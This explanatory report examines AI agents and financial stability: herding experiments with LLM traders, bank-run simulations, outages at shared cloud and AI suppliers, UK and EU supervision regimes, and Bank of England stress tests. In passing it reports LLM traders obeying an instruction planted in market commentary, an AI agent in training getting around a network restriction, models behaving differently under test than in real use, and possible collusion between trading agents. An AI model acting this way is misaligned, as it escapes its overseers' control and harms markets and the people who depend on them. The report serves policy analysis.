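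The researchers gave every trader the same text, so the traders did not all arrive at a false belief independently. The text also contained an instruction, so the experiment partly measures whether LLMs obey instructions planted in what they read. A conventional program that traded only on the value estimate would have ignored the instruction. The experiment had no human participants, so it does not show whether human traders would have resisted eight unanimous commentators.

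Ross and colleagues ran each condition five times with accurate information and three times with commentary. That is probably enough to establish an effect this large, but not to find rare disasters. If a crash occurs in one run in ten, there is a 73% chance that three runs will include no crash.

Every simulated market also used only one LLM, so the simulations did not test what the formula describes for markets where different models trade together. Nor did they vary the number of traders to see whether the floor persists, which Ross and colleagues name as a test still to be done.

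### Bank runs with LLM depositors

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) simulates the US bank runs of March 2023, using LLMs to represent human depositors. It models Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), First Republic and a safer regional bank, each with 50 depositors. In each round, which represents about four hours, depositors see the bank's finances, the share of depositors who withdrew in the previous round and posts from their contacts. They then withdraw or stay, and may write a post. Rajan and Ruaño used Twitter data from the crisis to set how quickly worry spreads between depositors.

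They first compared the LLM, GPT-4.1 mini, with people in a published laboratory experiment. Participants chose between a bank with high returns that was vulnerable to runs and a safer one with lower returns, and then decided whether to withdraw early. Like the people, the LLM moved towards the safer bank as the first became more vulnerable, and withdrew early much more often only when vulnerability was high. But its choices varied less than people's, a pattern Zhang and colleagues also found when they used LLMs to repeat business experiments. Giving the model examples of how to respond made it match people less closely.

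This check covers only the first round of decisions in one experiment, so it provides little evidence of how well the LLM imitates people who have watched others withdraw for several rounds, which drives a run.

In the main LLM simulation, SVB failed after paying out 30% of its deposits and First Republic after 40%, while the regional bank lost 6% and survived. Of the depositors with savings above the insurance limit, 81% withdrew, compared with 35% of insured depositors. The order of failures matches what happened, but much of it came from the researchers' settings. They scripted SVB's rising risk of default and set the regional bank to receive only a fifth as much alarm from SVB as First Republic did.

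The rules may also explain the amounts withdrawn. Each bank could pay out at most 10% of its deposits per round, and regulators closed SVB once withdrawals passed 25% and First Republic once they passed 35%. If depositors asked for more than the maximum every round, SVB would close at exactly 30% and First Republic at exactly 40%. These results come from a single run.

Rajan and Ruaño varied the links between the banks in a larger set of 4,900 runs, though it is unclear whether LLMs or a simple written rule made the decisions. First Republic never failed when there were no links. It failed in one of 20 runs when only the social network was active, and in four when only shared customers linked the banks. It failed in 13 when both links were active, and in 17 when news of SVB's troubles also spread directly. A supervisor who tested each link separately would have badly underestimated the risk.

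The paper also reports a tipping point in news spread, below which First Republic usually survives. This is hard to reconcile with the 13 failures in 20 runs when no news spread directly.

The simulation is weak evidence about herding by AI agents. The published prompt for the single-bank version tells the model that depositors are more likely to withdraw if their neighbours are worried or if many people withdrew in the previous round. A written rule with the same tendencies produced similar patterns, so the results come mainly from the links between banks and the rules for withdrawals. A supervisor could probably use the cheaper written rule to explore which links matter.

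### Do AI agents copy one another?

A better test of copying has traders act one after another. Each gets a private clue about whether the asset is good or bad and can see earlier trades. Hansen and Lee (2025) used LLMs to repeat a classic herding experiment of this kind, first run on finance professionals. In an information cascade, traders ignore their own clues and follow the crowd, so later trades add no new information.

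*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) found that the LLMs herded less than the professionals. The LLMs followed their private clue in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for people. Cascades accounted for 0% to 9% of the LLMs' decisions and about 20% of people's. Seung Jung Lee, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, is an author of both papers.

When Hansen and Lee explicitly told the agents to maximise profit, the agents began to follow the crowd when this was profitable. They still missed most of those opportunities, and they made more unprofitable trades by following the crowd than agents without the instruction. A bank that tunes a trading agent for profit might therefore unintentionally increase herding, and testing the model before tuning would not reveal this.

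Presentation also affected the models' decisions. Hansen and Lee swapped two colour labels so that red meant good news and green meant bad, and restated the probabilities in full. About a quarter of all decisions then became plain errors, such as buying on bad news, and cascades became more common. The models had probably learned the convention that red means danger. This could cause problems in real markets, since Chinese trading screens usually show rising prices in red.

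None of these conditions resembled a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically why that matters. Let k be the strength of copying, meaning the fraction of the other agents' average behaviour that each agent adds to its own. In a large group:

group average = average without copying ÷ (1 − k)

If k is 0.5, copying doubles the effect of any shock. When k is constant, copying amplifies shocks from elsewhere but does not create any. If agents defer more to each other under stress, copying can create a shock itself. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's numerical examples, average harm without copying is always 0.15. With copying, the average is 0.17 in calm periods, when k is 0.1, and 0.38 if k rises to 0.6 under stress, even though every agent runs on a different model and none has received worse news of its own.

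Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption that k rises under stress a conjecture and note that no experiment has tested it. They suggest repeating the herding experiment with less time to decide, poorer or conflicting clues, or prompts that raise the penalty for being wrong alone. The experiment would need to test the same agents in calm and stressful conditions, because a low k in calm conditions does not show how much k rises under stress.

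### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to disagree about whether AI agents herd because they test different ways in which agents can end up selling together. Suppose a false rumour says that a bond fund is hiding losses, and 30 AI agents hold shares in it. If all 30 read the rumour and believe it, they sell even if none of them can see what the others do, which is the case Ross and colleagues tested. If only one agent reads the rumour and the others sell because they saw it sell, the others are copying, as in Hansen and Lee's experiment. If all 30 know the rumour is false but expect the others to redeem, each may still redeem to avoid bearing the cost of the others' withdrawals, which is a self-fulfilling run, as in the fund game.

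An agent can therefore do well in one experiment and badly in another. If it trusts its own information over the crowd, it avoids copying others, but it also sells when that information is the false commentary. The depositors in Rajan and Ruaño's simulation see others withdraw and also stand to lose money if the bank fails, so the simulation cannot separate copying from a self-fulfilling run.

The remedies differ as well. In the fund game, the fund could pay redeemers 0.80 instead of 1, so that they bore the full cost of the hurried sale. Each investor who stayed would then receive 2θ however many others left, which would remove the reason for a self-fulfilling run. This change would not help with agents that believed the same false report. It would probably not stop the Q-learning investors from running either, because after a series of defaults they would still learn to redeem. Hiding recent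 trades would reduce copying but have no effect on agents that all read the same news.

### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has begun a larger experiment with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) will place LLM agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compare them with managers that follow written rules. The institutions want to know how the agents interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike.

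A poster for BIS's *Project Logos* lists amplification under stress and possible interventions to change the agents' behaviour among the project's questions. The planned outputs are a working prototype and a report. In late August 2026 the project's web page, last updated on 4 June, still listed it as ongoing and contained no results.

The market experiments compared LLMs with traders who bought and sold at random, so the comparison with rule-based managers would fill a gap. Rule-based managers can also herd, for instance if they all must sell when losses reach 10%, so the comparison could show how much herding LLMs add. To tell whether managers herd because they have the same information or because they copy each other, the central banks would need to run the same shock with and without letting managers see each other's trades. They would also need to mix several LLMs in the same market,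 because a simulation with one model cannot show whether using different suppliers helps.

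## Records of outages: shared suppliers of software and AI

The AI agents in those simulated markets never stopped working. In practice, a system can fail just when people need it, and organisations that share a supplier can lose service at the same time. Most of the evidence on outages comes from conventional software and cloud computing, in which organisations rent servers in a supplier's data centres. There are fewer records of AI models going out of service, and they contain little about the effect on the public.

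### Outages in finance, food and government

| Incident | Main services lost | Fallback | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | Windows computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and government offices | Paper and phone lines | Hours to about ten days |
| Cyberattack on United Natural Foods (UNFI), June 2025 | Orders and deliveries to US grocers | Manual workarounds | About three weeks |
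| Amazon Web Services (AWS), October 2025 | Banking apps and websites in several countries | Servers in other regions, where firms had prepared them | About 15 hours |
| Google Cloud, London, October 2026 | Card payments and remote court hearings | Phone lines at some banks | About eight hours for most customers |
| Cyberattack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), November 2026 | New benefit claims and online accounts | Phone lines and jobcentres | Six days for Universal Credit, longer for other services |

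CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update made computers crash whenever they started. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time because the machines could not stay running long enough to download a fix. The US Social Security Administration closed its local offices to the public that day. An organisation's recovery time depended mostly on how many technicians it had and how widely its machines were scattered.

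Amazon traced the AWS outage to two automated programs that maintained the internet addresses of a database service in Virginia. One program was running late and overwrote new addresses with old ones. The other then deleted the old ones as out of date, which left none. Engineers restored the database within about three hours, without having to visit customers' machines. Full recovery took most of a day because other Amazon services depended on the database and had built up backlogs. The outage also caused trouble in the UK for customers of Lloyds Bank and users of the tax authority's website. *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cites the outage as a sign of how heavily UK finance depends on a few suppliers.

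The Google failure began just after 7am on 20 October 2026 in one of the company's three London zones, which are groups of data centres designed to fail independently. Google blamed a "power event". According to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*, customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours, and the outage also disrupted the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales. People reported problems at Lloyds, HSBC and Royal Mail too, but according to The Indian Express' *Google Cloud outage triggers service disruptions across UK banks and websites* (2026), nobody had confirmed that all of these problems came from Google, or even that the companies used its services.

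Reports on the DWP outage describe an attack on the department's own systems rather than a supplier's failure, which makes it a useful comparison. The department detected the attack on a Thursday night and took services offline as a precaution (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). On the Friday, nobody could make a new claim for Universal Credit or Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit (Cybernews, *UK government’s benefits system taken offline after cyber incident*). The department moved 600 civil servants to its phone lines. It also promised not to penalise people who missed appointments because of the attack (IBTimes UK, *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*). Universal Credit's online platform returned after six days, but AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled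 cyber-attack* (2026) listed pensions and Personal Independence Payment services as still offline on 2 December.

Accounts differ on whether the attack disrupted payments. The department said that regular payments continued as normal. Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026) mentions claimants who reported late or missing money, and HeadTopics' *Bank of England*, a German news summary, says the attack interrupted payments. A few late payments seem more likely than a general stop, which millions of people would have noticed.

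New applicants were worse off, since they had no regular payment to continue. A short closure can also delay their claims for much longer than it lasts. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims a week and can process 11,000. If it closes for six days and everyone applies when it reopens, about 8,600 extra claims arrive, and clearing them takes almost nine weeks. In a recession the agency might have no spare capacity, and the backlog would not clear until it did.

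UNFI, the main distributor to the supermarket chain Whole Foods, shut down parts of its network after finding an intruder on 5 June 2025. Some shops ran short of goods, and the company later estimated $350 million to $400 million in lost sales. A demand model at one of those shops could have mistaken empty shelves for low demand, as it could during panic buying. Attacks on shared software can also spoil food. Pylas mentions British meat suppliers whose fridges warmed up overnight after hackers targeted software that supermarkets use across Europe.

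No one in these accounts lost a benefit, a loan or a food delivery because an AI model was unavailable. Such cases seem likely as agencies come to depend on AI, but for now they are conjecture.

### When an AI model goes out of service

AI models have ordinary technical failures too. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT gave many users errors for more than ten hours after a routine update cut a large number of OpenAI's servers off from the network.

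A supplier may also withdraw a working model because it doubts that the model is safe. Customers lost access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for a time after its launch in mid-2026. That September, OpenAI announced a pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got around a network restriction. The press mostly described this as a pause in training, and it is unclear how much it affected customers.

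A pause in tool use would affect some public services much more than others. A chat assistant that only answers eligibility questions could keep running, but an agent that looks up a claim and updates the file would have to stop. The end of such a pause is also hard to predict. Google's engineers could restore power within hours, but OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its added safeguards. An agency that uses AI agents should therefore have a plan for going weeks without them.

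### Two suppliers on one cloud

The obvious precaution is a second supplier, which helps much less if both depend on the same cloud. Suppose an agency uses one AI supplier and keeps another as a backup. Each supplier's own faults make its model unavailable 0.5% of the time, and any cloud is down 0.2% of the time. If the two suppliers use different clouds and all faults are independent:

each supplier unavailable = 1 − 0.995 × 0.998 = 0.7%

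both unavailable = 0.7% × 0.7% = 0.005%

If they share a cloud, both are unavailable whenever it is down, plus the rare times when both have faults of their own:

both unavailable = 0.2% + 0.998 × 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.2025%

| | One supplier unavailable | Both unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Different clouds | 61 hours a year | 26 minutes a year |
| Same cloud | 61 hours a year | 18 hours a year |

An agency that asked each supplier for its reliability record would see 61 hours in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, it would have to ask which cloud each model runs on, and often what that cloud depends on. ITPro quotes the head of a payments company who doubts that many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one.

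On 18 November 2025, many people could not reach two rival AI services, ChatGPT and Claude, because both relied on Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic. Cloudflare explained that a database change had doubled the size of a file its machine-learning system used to detect bots. The file exceeded a fixed limit, and the software that read it crashed. The language models were probably still working.

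Some suppliers run on several clouds at once to avoid depending on a single one. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that Form3, which processes payments for banks, says it does this to keep payments moving if one cloud fails. Using several clouds costs more, and it works best for software that behaves identically wherever it runs.

### Why changing models is harder than changing servers

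A program that calculates a benefit payment gives the same answer on an Amazon server as on a Google one, but another company's language model may answer the same prompt differently. Developers adjust the wording of prompts until one model follows them reliably, and they write the surrounding software to handle that model's output format. If the supplier has trained the model further on an agency's cases, the agency usually cannot move that version to another supplier.

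The agency's evidence that the system works also applies only to the model it tested. Banks face a similar problem under formal principles for managing the risks of models, set by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Breeden lists independent validation among the topics the PRA discussed with banks when applying these principles to AI. A bank that switched models during an outage would have to use an unvalidated one, unless it had validated the replacement beforehand.

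Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications a week and uses a model to decide whether each one includes the right evidence. The main model and its substitute are each right 95% of the time. If they make their mistakes on different applications, they disagree on 1,000 applications a week. If the agency switched to the substitute on a Wednesday, the error rate would stay the same, but hundreds of people that week would get a different decision from the one the main model would have given, and some would appeal.

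The substitute may also classify more cases as uncertain. If the agency sends uncertain cases to staff, and their share rises from 5% with the main model to 15% with the substitute, the weekly queue grows from 500 cases to 1,500. A cut-off set for the main model's scores may correspond to a quite different level of uncertainty in the substitute's scores.

Agencies could measure all this in advance by running the substitute model on a small sample of live cases without acting on its answers. At 200 cases a week, the agency in the example would have about 2,600 comparisons after three months, enough to estimate the rate of disagreement to within about one percentage point. Staff would still need to check some of the cases where the models disagreed to see which was right.

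Few organisations may be ready to switch suppliers soon. HeadTopics reports that a panel of AI experts at the Bank of England expects AI to spread faster than suppliers become easier to replace. The panel also pointed to shortages of computing power and skilled staff. Its members include employees of Amazon and Microsoft, which have little commercial reason to exaggerate how hard it is to leave a supplier.

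### Would a small agency do better on its own?

A small agency would probably have more outages if it ran everything itself. Large cloud suppliers have engineers on duty day and night and spare data centres, which a county benefits office could not afford. The two cloud failures in the first table ended within a day, while UNFI and DWP, whose own systems were attacked, took much longer to recover. This comparison exaggerates the suppliers' advantage, because restoring systems after an attack is slower than correcting a fault. But a failed server at a small agency rarely makes the news, so in-house systems may fail more often than the published records show.

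Even if shared suppliers are more reliable, they make it harder to find an alternative when something fails. Suppose two banks running their own systems would each be down for 20 hours a year, and a shared cloud would cut this to 10. For a household with an account at each bank, both would be down at once for less than three minutes a year if their failures were independent, compared with 10 hours on the shared cloud. But someone who needs two services at once, such as a bank and a benefit website, is better off if the services share a supplier. With the same outage rates, at least one service would be down for about 40 hours a year on separate systems and 10 hours on a shared one.

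It therefore makes sense for a small agency to use a large supplier for its main system and keep a fallback that does not depend on that supplier. For simple tasks, the fallback could be an open-weight model, which anyone may download, running on the agency's own computers. It might be less capable than the supplier's model, but nobody could switch it off remotely. For urgent payments, a list of last month's recipients and a way of paying them would be more useful than any model.

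### Britain's critical third parties regime

Financial regulators used to deal with suppliers mainly through the banks that bought from them. A law passed in 2023 lets the UK Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then jointly oversee the supplier and can set rules, demand information and investigate. Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*.

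The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any companies. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee demanded that it designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Breeden replied in April that an AI provider could qualify if its failure would threaten financial stability. That month, CNA reported that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was "perplexed at the apparent inertia" of the Treasury, and that a minister expected the first decisions in 2026.

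In July, the Treasury designated the European or British arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Many investment firms use BlackRock's Aladdin platform to help manage their portfolios, so an error in it could mislead them all at once even if it stayed online.

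The Treasury has thus met most of the committee's demand on cloud providers, but by early December it had not designated any company whose main business is AI models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to such models, but oversight covers only the services that the authorities consider systemic. Neither HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* nor the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) mentions AI models. One reason to wait is that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged in April that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, though it warned that this could change quickly.

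In a letter summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026), the minister Rachel Blake wrote that designation as a critical third party implies no judgement about a supplier's reliability and leaves banks responsible for their own arrangements. Google's London outage came three months after its designation. The FCA and the PRA asked the company for information, so the regime gave them a direct route to the supplier, but three months is too short to tell whether it reduces outages. The regime covers only services to finance, so the regulators can use it to press Google about Revolut's payments, but not about court hearings, benefit claims or food deliveries that depend on the same data centres.

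### The EU's equivalent

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, allows three EU financial regulators to name critical technology suppliers and supervise them directly. In November 2025 they designated 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (Reuters, *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*, 2025). The list also includes IBM, Bloomberg and the telecoms company Orange (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*). The total was still 19 in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*).

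A supplier's head office and main engineering teams may be outside the regulators' reach. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the EU's control over cloud providers could remain limited even though some of their European subsidiaries are on the list. In the AWS outage of 2025, for example, European customers lost services because of a fault in Virginia. British regulators have signed an agreement to share information on suppliers that fall under both the British and EU regimes. This helps with European coordination but does not extend their powers to the United States.

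DORA also requires financial firms themselves to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical function. For a cloud server, that may mean a contract with another provider and a rehearsed move. For an AI model that helps decide who gets a loan, it would also require a tested replacement and an estimate of how many applicants would receive a different decision.

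## Official exercises and testing rules

Regulators cannot learn how dozens of firms would react to the same event by overseeing suppliers one at a time. The Bank of England runs exercises to find out, and also tests how firms cope when payments or settlement fail. None of the exercises or tests it had completed by early December 2026 was designed to test firms' own AI systems. Several newer exercises involve AI, but most treat it as the cause of the problem, for instance as a tool for attackers.

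### The first system-wide exercise

In its first system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England (2024) asked around 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses how they would act in a sudden market shock. These firms accounted for more than 60% of trading in gilts (UK government bonds). Bank staff also spoke to about 20 other firms.

Staff began by collecting data on firms' positions and modelling how hard different shocks would hit them. They then wrote a scenario lasting ten working days, in which geopolitical tensions push gilt yields up by 1.15 percentage points and the extra interest on highly rated corporate bonds up by 1.3 points. Moves of about this size had happened before, but in separate crises, in 2022 and 2020. In the scenario, a mid-sized hedge fund also defaults, several countries including the UK lose a notch of their credit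 rating, and sovereign wealth funds announce they will hold less government debt. Firms received a day-by-day account of these events, along with figures for around 40 market variables.

Round 1 began in November 2023, according to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* page. Funds, insurers and pension schemes calculated their losses for each day and explained what they would do. Banks reported how much they would lend and how many bonds they would buy from clients. All participants estimated margin, the cash or securities that a firm must hand over when a trade moves against it. Bank staff added up the answers, scaled them to cover firms that had not taken part, and compared what each firm expected of the others with what the others planned to do.

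Before Round 2, in 2024, staff used the first answers to make the scenario more severe, with corporate bonds falling further and short-term borrowing becoming harder to get. Staff also told firms where their expectations looked wrong, and the firms reconsidered their plans.

### What the first answers missed

The most serious mismatch concerned repo, a short-term loan in which the borrower hands over bonds as security. More than half of the fund managers counted on extra repo to meet urgent needs for cash. Over a third of these managers had at least one fund that every participating bank would have refused. The banks had enough money to lend but worried about which client might fail next.

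A test of a single fund would have missed this. If ten funds each plan to borrow £100 million from a bank that will lend £300 million in total, each plan looks sound by itself, but at least seven funds will not get the full amount.

Firms also overestimated how much extra margin clearing houses would demand at the start of a trade. The typical estimate by firms that deal directly with a clearing house was nine times the clearing house's own. Firms had assumed the same percentage rise as in earlier crises, but clearing houses had since added those crises to the data behind their models, so they already held more margin and needed a smaller increase. This is a small example of distribution shift, because the refitted models changed the relation between market shocks and margin increases that firms had learned from the past. The error was on the safe side this time, but the Bank warned that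 the same method could produce underestimates in another shock.

Firms other than banks and clearing houses faced a total of about £94 billion of margin calls. They met most of these by handing over bonds, and some then sold assets to rebuild their reserves. The gilt market only narrowly coped. Sales used up 70% of what banks were willing to buy before demanding a wider gap between buying and selling prices. Selling another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

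The corporate bond market could not absorb all the sales. On the Bank's rounded figures, firms wanted to sell about £7.5 billion of highly rated sterling bonds, but banks were willing to hold only about £4 billion until other buyers arrived. Five banks accounted for 85% of that £4 billion. Some of the selling came from pension schemes whose pre-agreed instructions required fund managers to sell particular assets at almost any price, so rules written by people can cause herding too.

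The Bank also noticed that many firms measure risk in similar ways, using recent data. As a crisis drops out of that data, their risk limits may loosen together, then tighten together in the next shock. This could happen without firms copying or communicating with each other, and a machine-learning system trained on the same recent data would probably have the same weakness.

Some of the exercise's results were soon out of date. Hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market on the exercise's starting date, 31 October 2023, but a year later they owed about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if a similar shock then led banks to cut this lending by 10%, hedge funds might sell up to £5 billion more gilts, which would more than double the sales in the exercise.

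The method's main weakness is that firms only described what they would do. The Bank calls the results hypothetical and more useful for understanding behaviour than for predicting losses. The Bank also lacked direct answers from most small firms, and the two-week scenario was too short to show how banks would fare once borrowers began to default. Still, comparing the firms' answers revealed wrong expectations that no firm could have found from its own records.

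### How the exercise would work with AI agents

A fund manager can say how she would react to a shock. If an LLM agent makes the decisions, the firm may have to run the agent through the scenario to learn how it would react, and one run would not be enough.

Imagine ten bond funds that each let an agent decide how much to sell. In 30 runs of the scenario, each agent sells £50 million 20 times and £500 million ten times. Every fund reports the average, £200 million, and the organiser adds these up to £2 billion, well within the £4 billion that banks would buy. The risk depends on whether the agents have their bad runs together:

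| | Expected total sales | Chance that sales exceed £4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Agents decide independently | £2 billion | About 1 in 300 |
| All agents make the same choice | £2 billion | 1 in 3 |

The organiser would therefore need the results of every run and the name of the model behind each agent. It would ideally also give all the agents the same sequence of news, because separate tests at ten firms would not show whether their agents make similar choices.

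In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026) argued that AI makes multi-round exercises more important and should change how central banks run them. Her suggestions included a "digital twin" of the financial system, a simulation in which a supervisor could study how participants interact. She also mentioned evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. An agent that recognised the Bank's scenario as an exercise might sell less than it would in a crisis. Firms could partly check for this by comparing the agent's decisions in the exercise with those it made on volatile days in real markets.

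### Tests of cyberattacks and outages

The Bank of England's operational tests start from a service that has already failed. In its 2022 test, the Bank asked providers and users of a British retail payment scheme what they would do if payment data were corrupted. According to the Bank's *thematic findings 2022 cyber stress test*, the exercise did not examine controls that might have prevented or detected the problem. Firms could adapt the scenario to their own systems if they kept it equally severe. One of the main lessons listed on the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page is that firms should plan to soften the effects of a missed payment, for example by providing credit, as well as finding another way to make it.

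The 2024 test covered the settlement of transactions between financial firms. According to Financial Institutions News, its three versions were a suspected cyberattack, a confirmed one and a longer one. Participants modelled the scenario well but did not fully understand the Financial Policy Committee's limit for tolerable disruption, or how an outage could grow into a financial crisis. Some had not tested all their workarounds.

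This design would suit a test of dependence on an AI supplier, because nobody has to estimate how likely the supplier is to fail. For example, a lender might receive 1,000 applications a day, have enough staff to review 200 by hand, and have decided that nobody should wait more than five working days. If its model became unavailable on a Monday morning, 1,600 applications would be waiting by Tuesday evening. Reviewing them by hand would take eight working days, so the lender would break its limit.

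Exercises that assume everyone knows about the failure leave out a large part of the problem with AI, because a model can stay online and give bad answers for weeks. A test of this would have to give staff only the information they would really have, such as a rise in complaints, and measure how long they took to switch the model off. The "suspected attack" version from 2024 comes closest, since firms had to decide what to do before they knew what was wrong.

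The Bank launched its 2026 test in April and expects to publish findings in summer 2027. The test covers disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers, and its scenario matches that of SIMEX26, an industry simulation. Business Quarter reported that a joint group of financial firms and authorities simulated a global cloud failure in October, and this was presumably SIMEX26. The Bank will invite all systemically important firms in rotation, but taking part is voluntary. It can also invite companies it does not regulate as observers and advisers, which would be a way to involve AI developers.

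The Bank plans to add frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, to these tests in 2027, using a scenario in which the models contribute to cyber incidents and disrupt services. Firms appear to share the concern, since 88% of respondents to the Bank and FCA's survey expected the cyber abilities of such models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

### The call for AI-specific stress tests

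*BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that in October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, told MPs on the Treasury Committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk yet from the use of AI in financial markets. He named herding as a possible future risk. In January 2026 the MPs accused regulators of waiting to see what happened, and recommended that the Bank and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI.

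In her reply of 1 April, Breeden rejected the accusation but neither accepted nor refused the recommendation outright. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and described three related kinds of work. The Bank was analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption to inform its wider stress tests, adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests, and working with foreign partners to simulate AI trading agents. The letter gave no date for an exercise in which firms would test their own AI systems against the same shock.

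By October the Bank was considering an exercise closer to what the MPs wanted. A Bloomberg report in Claims Journal cited a person familiar with the matter who said that the options for the next system-wide exercise included turmoil caused by AI. Two others stressed that the Bank had decided nothing and had other options. In the exercise already under way, on private markets, AI is only part of the shock, through a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to AI development.

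In November, Hall warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the ability to trade easily without moving prices (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Collusion would need a different test from herding. A supervisor would look for agents that keep prices favourable to themselves in calm markets, without a shock.

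Two weeks later, in its November stability report, the Bank of England wrote that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank also considered in the report what could happen if agents at different firms reacted to similar information. At the press conference, according to Milliken and Seers, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing new AI models before and after their release. Such tests would examine the model itself, so a bank would still need to know how the model behaves with the bank's own instructions, data and customers.

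The table shows how far each exercise had got by early December 2026.

| Exercise | Part played by AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First system-wide exercise | Not a stated subject | Finished in November 2024 |
| Cyber stress tests of 2022 and 2024 | Not a stated subject | Finished |
| Industry simulation of a cloud failure | Not a stated subject | Held in October 2026 |
| 2026 operational test | Not a stated subject | Under way, findings due in summer 2027 |
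| Second system-wide exercise, on private markets | Part of the economic shock | Under way, due to end in 2027 |
| Simulated trading agents (Project Logos) | The system being tested | Under way, in an artificial market |
| Authorities' exercise on simultaneous incidents | Cause of the incidents | Scheduled for December 2026 |
| 2027 operational test | Source of cyber threats and disruption | Planned |
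| Next system-wide exercise | AI turmoil is one option | Undecided |

Project Logos is the only one of these exercises that tests AI itself, but its agents are not the systems that firms use.

### Kill switches and back-up systems

In her June speech, Breeden suggested exploring a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She compared it with a circuit breaker, which pauses trading when prices move too far. She also suggested exploring whether agents' goals could include the public interest.

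A switch that stopped only AI agents would be harder to build than a circuit breaker, because an exchange would have to know which orders came from agents. It would also stop agents that were buying. In the first system-wide exercise, the gilt market held up because purchases roughly matched sales, and removing buyers could have upset that balance. The switch would not cancel margin calls either. A pension fund that owed cash on Friday would still owe it, and its staff would have to sell the bonds without the agent.

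Breeden's ideas on back-up systems were mostly about cyberattacks. She asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, as in Ukraine's 2022 "Power Banking" programme. She also asked whether important firms should have completely separate back-up systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from bare machines. These measures would help keep payments moving, but lending decisions would be harder to transfer.

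### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

UK financial regulators mostly apply the same rules to a firm whatever technology it uses. In her April letter, Breeden defended this approach as flexible and focused on results. Its strongest advantage is that the rules still apply when AI changes. Detailed rules written in 2022 for credit-scoring models would have fitted the trading agents of 2026 badly, but a general duty on firms to understand and control their models covers both.

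The PRA's principles on model risk, published in 2023, take this form but include some factors relevant to AI. The PRA met banks' chief risk officers in October 2025 to discuss applying them, and the topics included overfitting (learning accidental patterns in past data) and continuous monitoring. A bank that checked for overfitting and monitored its models continuously would catch some of the failures that appear in a shock.

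Breeden also pointed to support from industry, as many respondents to a 2022 discussion paper had seen no regulatory barriers to the safe adoption of AI. This is weak evidence that the rules are sufficient, because rules that leave firms free to adopt AI can still fail to protect the public when that AI goes wrong.

By June, Breeden herself was less confident. She said that the frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that involving a person in every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, read this as a possible change of policy after years of insisting that existing rules were enough. But Breeden said only that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed", which is more tentative than the headline.

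Since the spring, the regulators have kept to their existing approach. In May, *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* told firms to find and repair software weaknesses faster, but said in a footnote that it introduced no new expectations. The regulators' draft guidance on cyber risk, open for comment until 26 February 2027, also clarifies existing requirements and adds no rules.

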